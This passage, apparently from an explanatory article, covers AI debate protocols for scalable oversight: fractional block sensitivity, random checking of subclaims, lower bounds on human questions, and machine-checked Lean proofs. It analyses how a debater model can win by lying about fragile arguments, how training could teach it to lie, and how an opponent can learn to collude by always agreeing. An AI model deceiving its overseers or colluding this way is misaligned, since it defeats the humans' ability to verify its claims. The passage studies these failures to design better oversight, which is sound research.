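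The program gives every sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more. For each subclaim, the blocks that contain it may have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total that all the weights can reach:

maximise Σ w_B, subject to Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks containing each subclaim

Roughly speaking, this counts the separate ways to overturn the conclusion, and uses fractions where they overlap.

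A second program gives weights to the subclaims instead. Each subclaim i gets a weight tᵢ of zero or more, and the weights inside every sensitive block must add up to at least 1. The aim is now the smallest total:

minimise Σ tᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over the subclaims in each sensitive block

By a standard theorem, the two programs always have the same optimal total. So if someone finds weights for both with equal totals, both sets of weights are optimal.

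In the example with twelve papers, eight support the claim and the conclusion needs more than six, so overturning it requires changing at least two of the eight. In the first program, four disjoint pairs of these eight papers each get a weight of 1, for a total of 4. In the second, each of the eight gets a weight of ½. Every sensitive block contains at least two of them, so its weights add up to at least 1, and the total is again 4. The sensitivity is therefore 4, which equals this example's ρ in prover-estimator debate. Li and colleagues show that the two measures are equivalent.

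If all q subclaims must be true (the AND rule), each subclaim is a sensitive block on its own. Giving each block a weight of 1 makes the first total q. In the second program, each subclaim needs a weight of at least 1, so the total is again q.

The sensitivity depends on Alice's answers as well as on the rule. Suppose she argues that a proof fails because step 37 is wrong and all the other steps are right. Only reversing her answer about step 37 would overturn this conclusion, so the sensitivity is 1 and Bob always picks that step. Under AND, a claim that something is false is easy to check as long as Alice can say where the fault is.

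Bob can prove his objection to the judge with weights from the first program. For the 50 papers, he lists each paper as its own block, and the total of 50 is far above a threshold of 4. He never has to list more than q blocks. Finding the weights is easy for a majority vote of any size, but for an arbitrary rule the second program can have a constraint for each of up to 2^q blocks. So Bob's calculation is sure to be quick only if the splits are small or the rule is simple.

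### Why a random pick is enough

Suppose Alice's claim is false, and let B be the set of subclaims that she answered wrongly. The agreed rule gives her claim when applied to her answers, but the opposite when applied to the correct answers. Reversing her answers on B therefore changes the result, so B is a sensitive block, and its weights in the second program add up to at least 1.

Bob picks each subclaim with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight. The total is at most ρ, because her argument passed his check. His chance of picking a subclaim in B is therefore at least

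1 / ρ

If he picks one, Alice has to defend a false answer at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. By the end of d levels, she has lost with a probability of at least

1 / ρᵈ

If Alice is honest, keeps her arguments within the threshold, and can answer every subclaim, she never loses. The judge can therefore repeat the debate many times and reject her claim if she loses once.

With 99 papers at each of three levels and a threshold of 4, a single debate has a probability of at least 1/4³ = 1/64 of catching a lie, and 191 debates together have a probability of at least 95%. Each debate ends with one question to a person, while the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. Doubly-efficient debate would also need only one question to a person, but Alice would have to write out the whole tree.

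The threshold is a choice between accepting more fragile arguments and running fewer debates. This table gives the cost for three levels of twelve papers, which have 1,728 leaves:

| Most fragile argument allowed | ρ | Smallest chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 papers support the claim, and more than 6 must | 2 | 1 in 8 | 23 |
| 8 support it, and more than 6 must | 4 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
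| 7 support it, and more than 6 must | 7 | 1 in 343 | 1,027 |
| All 12 support it, and all 12 must | 12 | 1 in 1,728 | 5,176 |

In the last row, it would be cheaper to check every leaf.

The number of levels matters as much as the threshold, because limiting it prevents Alice from hiding a very fragile argument in many small steps. In her false argument that RSA-2048 is prime, each split has only two parts and a sensitivity of 2, so each would pass a threshold of 4. But she needs about a thousand levels to reach a range that the judge can check, and the guaranteed chance of catching her would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

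### One strategy against every opponent

Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, the new one holds for each question separately and against every Alice. It holds even if she has far more computation than Bob or knows exactly where her argument is false, because she commits to her answers before he makes his draw. Bob only has to understand how the subclaims combine, whereas in the 2018 protocol he had to know which of them was false.

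Li and colleagues describe honest play as a dominant strategy for both debaters. A dominant strategy normally does at least as well as any other against every opponent. An honest Alice with a sturdy argument meets this standard, since she always wins. Bob meets it only approximately, because if he happened to know which subclaim was false, he would do better to choose it than to draw at random. Repeating the debate makes the difference small, because the random draws will almost certainly catch the lie anyway.

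The guarantee for honesty also doesn't cover a true claim that has only fragile arguments. Suppose exactly 50 of 99 papers support a claim, the threshold is 4, and the judge checks papers directly after one split. If Alice tells the truth, Bob objects and she loses. If she lies and says that only 33 papers support the claim, 17 of the other 66 would have to change to overturn her false "no". The sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9, which is below the threshold. Bob then has a 17/66 chance of picking a paper she lied about, so she wins 74% of the time. Her chance of winning ten debates in a row would be only about 5%, but training that rewarded her after each debate would teach her to lie about this question.

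Li and colleagues say that training debaters towards a dominant strategy is much more stable and tractable in practice than training them towards a Stackelberg equilibrium, but they report no experiment. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*: a winning strategy may exist without the debaters ever learning it. Earlier theory mostly assumed that debaters already know how the judge will react, whereas in this model they have to learn it from the verdicts.

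In one of its examples, the same yes-or-no question is debated repeatedly, and Alice can defend her answer with either of two arguments. If she uses the good argument, the judge reaches the right answer whatever Bob says, but if she uses the bad one, the judge believes Bob. Neither debater knows which argument is good. Suppose each is trained to lose as few debates as possible in the worst case. Bob's worst case is to lose every debate however he plays, so always agreeing with Alice counts as an optimal strategy. If she starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument, which happens one time in four, he agrees, she wins, and she repeats the mistake forever. If Bob is instead scored only on losses he could have avoided, he learns to disagree, and Alice makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

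This model doesn't include obfuscated arguments, and Bob has less to learn in the October protocol because his odds are fixed in advance. But Lechner and colleagues also prove a more relevant result about unreliable judges. In ordinary learning from labelled examples of this kind, k wrong labels cause roughly k extra mistakes, but in debate k wrong verdicts can cause a multiple of k, even if the debaters cooperate. The multiple is larger for harder learning problems.

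The October protocol has its own problem with unreliable judges, because Li and colleagues assume that the judge always gets the leaves right. If the judge errs at random on 1% of them, an honest Alice will lose at least one of 191 debates about 85% of the time. So the judge could no longer reject a claim after a single loss, and would have to compare how often Alice loses with how often a liar would.

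### No protocol needs far fewer questions

Li and colleagues prove that a cleverer protocol couldn't reduce the number of questions by much. They assume that human judgement is a black box that answers one question at a time, and that no two leaves contain the same question.

The proof gives the side checking Alice's claim every other advantage. An honest Bob and the judge work together, see the whole tree of subclaims at once, choose each question in the light of earlier answers, and may talk to Alice as much as they like. Suppose that every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. For any plan that uses m questions, there is some way to change people's answers that reverses the conclusion but alters the probability that the checkers accept it by at most

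m / ρᵈ

The argument starts from the fact that no plan can cover every sensitive block well. Let R be the sensitivity of the whole tree. Take the best weights from the first linear program, which sum to R, and draw a block of leaves with probability proportional to its weight. The blocks containing any one leaf have a total weight of at most 1, so each leaf is in the drawn block with probability at most 1/R. On average, the drawn block therefore contains at most 1/R of the plan's expected questions, so at least one block contains no more than that.

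If people gave the opposite answers on exactly that block, the conclusion would change, but the checkers would notice only if they asked about a leaf in the block, which has probability at most m/R. The proof then shows that R is at least ρᵈ by finding a poorly covered set of branches at the top of the tree and a poorly covered set of leaves within each branch.

To be right 95% of the time whichever way people answer, the checkers need at least 0.9 × ρᵈ questions. With a sensitivity (ρ) of 4 and three levels (d), that is 58 questions. The protocol uses 191, about 3.3 times as many, and this ratio stays about the same at any depth.

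In the thousand-leaf debate, each of the three splits has a sensitivity of 10, so one question gives an advantage of at most 1/10³, the same 1 in 1,000 that Bob had by guessing. Questions that Bob settles privately, by predicting what people would say, also count towards m. If he checks 99 leaves before naming one for the judge, m is 100 and the limit is one tenth. This equals the share of Alice's lies that he catches.

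Under these assumptions, new scoring rules or extra rounds can't rescue a fragile argument. But the assumptions leave several ways out:

- **Leaves may share a question.** If a thousand steps all rely on the same lemma, one question about the lemma may settle them all.
- **A claim may have a sturdier argument.** The limit applies to a particular tree, and Alice may be able to find a better one.
- **Bob may know more than the leaves tell him.** In the proof, the checkers learn whether a subclaim is true only by asking about leaves. A mathematician can often see that a proposed lemma is false without tracing it down to its smallest steps. Barnes hoped for a protocol that could recognise such cases.
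- **Alice may not be able to keep up the pretence.** The proof lets her play in exactly the same way whichever set of human answers is real. If her limited abilities made this impossible, her behaviour might give her away.

Li and colleagues hope for the last possibility but don't have a protocol that uses it. Brown-Cohen had earlier suggested something of this kind, which was to ask a copy of Alice to factor a number whose factors Bob already knows. The remaining option is to look inside the black box.

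### Proofs without Bob

Chen and colleagues doubted some of debate's assumptions, including that the two models have equal abilities and that at least one has a reason to tell the truth. Their July 2026 protocols replace Bob with random checks.

Suppose a robust computation gives the same result even when up to a fraction ε of the human answers it relies on are wrong. In the version that uses cryptography, the judge then has to ask people a number of questions proportional to 1/ε. Another version is secure even if Alice has unlimited computation, but it takes more questions when later questions depend on earlier answers.

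According to Li and colleagues, this kind of robustness is low sensitivity in the special case where the judge samples all the answers with equal probability. The more important difference is how much of the computation Alice does. Chen and colleagues assume that everyone knows the full computation at the start and that Alice carries it out. In the October protocol, she works out only the branches that Bob draws.

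The proof that Chen and colleagues cite against extending this approach to every computation comes from *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024). It concerns a random oracle, an imaginary black box that gives each question a random answer and repeats that answer whenever the question is asked again. For any t, there are t-step computations for which no proof by Alice alone lets the judge ask the box far fewer than t questions. This is true even if she and the judge exchange many messages, and even if the proof only has to withstand cheating by an Alice with limited computation.

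Their method resembles the one behind the October limit. A computation can give different answers with two boxes that differ in a few random places, and a judge who asks too few questions can't tell which box is in use. Doubly-efficient debate avoids their result because Bob runs the whole computation and asks the questions himself, leaving only one for the judge. Bob's questions also count toward the October limit, so having him ask them doesn't avoid it.

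### Why the black box matters

In complexity theory, a result relativises if it remains true when everyone involved has access to the same black box, whatever is inside it. The 2018 debate theorem relativises. Chen and colleagues quote UK AISI's alignment team as saying that an interactive proof must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

The 1992 theorem about single provers doesn't relativise, although its method would suit fragile arguments well. The proof turns logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so "x and y" becomes x × y, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The judge can then test the resulting formula at values such as x = 17, which are neither true nor false. A lie about a single combination of true and false values, out of billions, changes the formula's value at almost every other point, so one random test is very likely to expose it. But if one of the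 steps is a question for a person, the judge has no formula to calculate, because an expert can't say whether a study is flawed when the answer to the previous question is 17.

The method works again if a low-degree polynomial can represent the black box. Chen and colleagues show that the judge then needs to query the box only once, no matter how fragile the computation is. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 in one variable agree at no more than 1,000 points, so if the judge picks a point at random from a trillion, a false answer passes with a probability of at most one in a billion. Such a box could hold a database, because there is a standard way to write a database as a polynomial.

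Nobody knows how to do this for human judgement. Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods will carry over, because someone would essentially have to "read the code" behind a person's answers. They leave open whether some weaker assumption about human judgement would be enough.

Irving noted in the comments on his 2025 post with Brown-Cohen that rewriting a problem as polynomials always produces plenty of independent evidence for the answer, which could make any argument stable. The protocol rules out this trick by also requiring an honest Alice to know the answers to her subclaims.

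### Proofs, contracts and other chains

A mathematical proof is the standard example of a true but fragile argument. If an honest Alice defends a theorem by splitting it into a thousand necessary steps all at once, she loses as soon as Bob objects. In the July 2026 version of the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to write a machine-checkable Lean proof for every mathematical subclaim and to debate only the less precise subclaims.

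Fragility does no harm in Lean because the checker examines every step. The rules for a valid step are a program that anyone can read, so checking a proof requires no human judgement, and neither Bob nor the judge has to guess where a mistake might be. Suppose a conclusion depends on a thousand-step proof and on a majority of twelve papers, eight of which support it. Each step adds 1 to the argument's sensitivity and the papers add 4, for a total of 1,004. If Lean checks the proof first, only the papers remain to be debated, and the sensitivity falls to 4.

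AI systems already learn from checks of this kind. Li and colleagues list automatically verifiable proofs among the training signals that have driven recent progress, and they say that models now carry out new mathematical research.

Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a formal statement of the problem, but people still have to judge whether that statement expresses what they meant. In the iceberg puzzle, for example, Lean could check the algebra, but the debaters would have to argue in ordinary language about whether the equations describe the physics of a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside.

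Brown-Cohen and colleagues express the optimistic hope that all important questions fall into two groups: those that depend precisely on every step, like mathematics, and those that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence, like much of science. The legal contract that motivated doubly-efficient debate seems to fit neither group, because it is as fragile as a proof but needs human judgement at every step.

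Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless answers but doesn't make a contract less fragile. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages and 101 people judge each one. Changing 51 of the 101,000 answers is enough to reverse the verdict on one passage, and therefore on the contract. So ε is about 0.05%, and the judge has to sample about 2,000 answers, more than the number of passages. Doubly-efficient debate can still handle the contract with very few questions, but only if the debaters can work through every passage.

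### The objection as a move in the game

In the October protocol, Bob has a move that ends the debate, but Alice must answer every subclaim before he can use it. The payoffs are simpler than in prover-estimator debate because they have no per-round rewards or rising stakes. The winner depends only on the checks during the debate and the judge's verdict on the last subclaim.

Bob has the same information links as before. If he follows the protocol, he picks a subclaim with fixed odds, so a modeller can replace that decision with a chance node. The influence diagram also needs a node for the sensitivity of each split, with arrows from Alice's decision and to her reward. The node's value follows from the agreed rule and Alice's answers, so the modeller doesn't have to guess how good Bob is at finding flaws. In the thousand-leaf debate, the value is 10 at every split. With a threshold of 4, Bob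 objects at the first split and Alice earns nothing for her lie. She would also earn nothing for a true claim that she defended in the same way.
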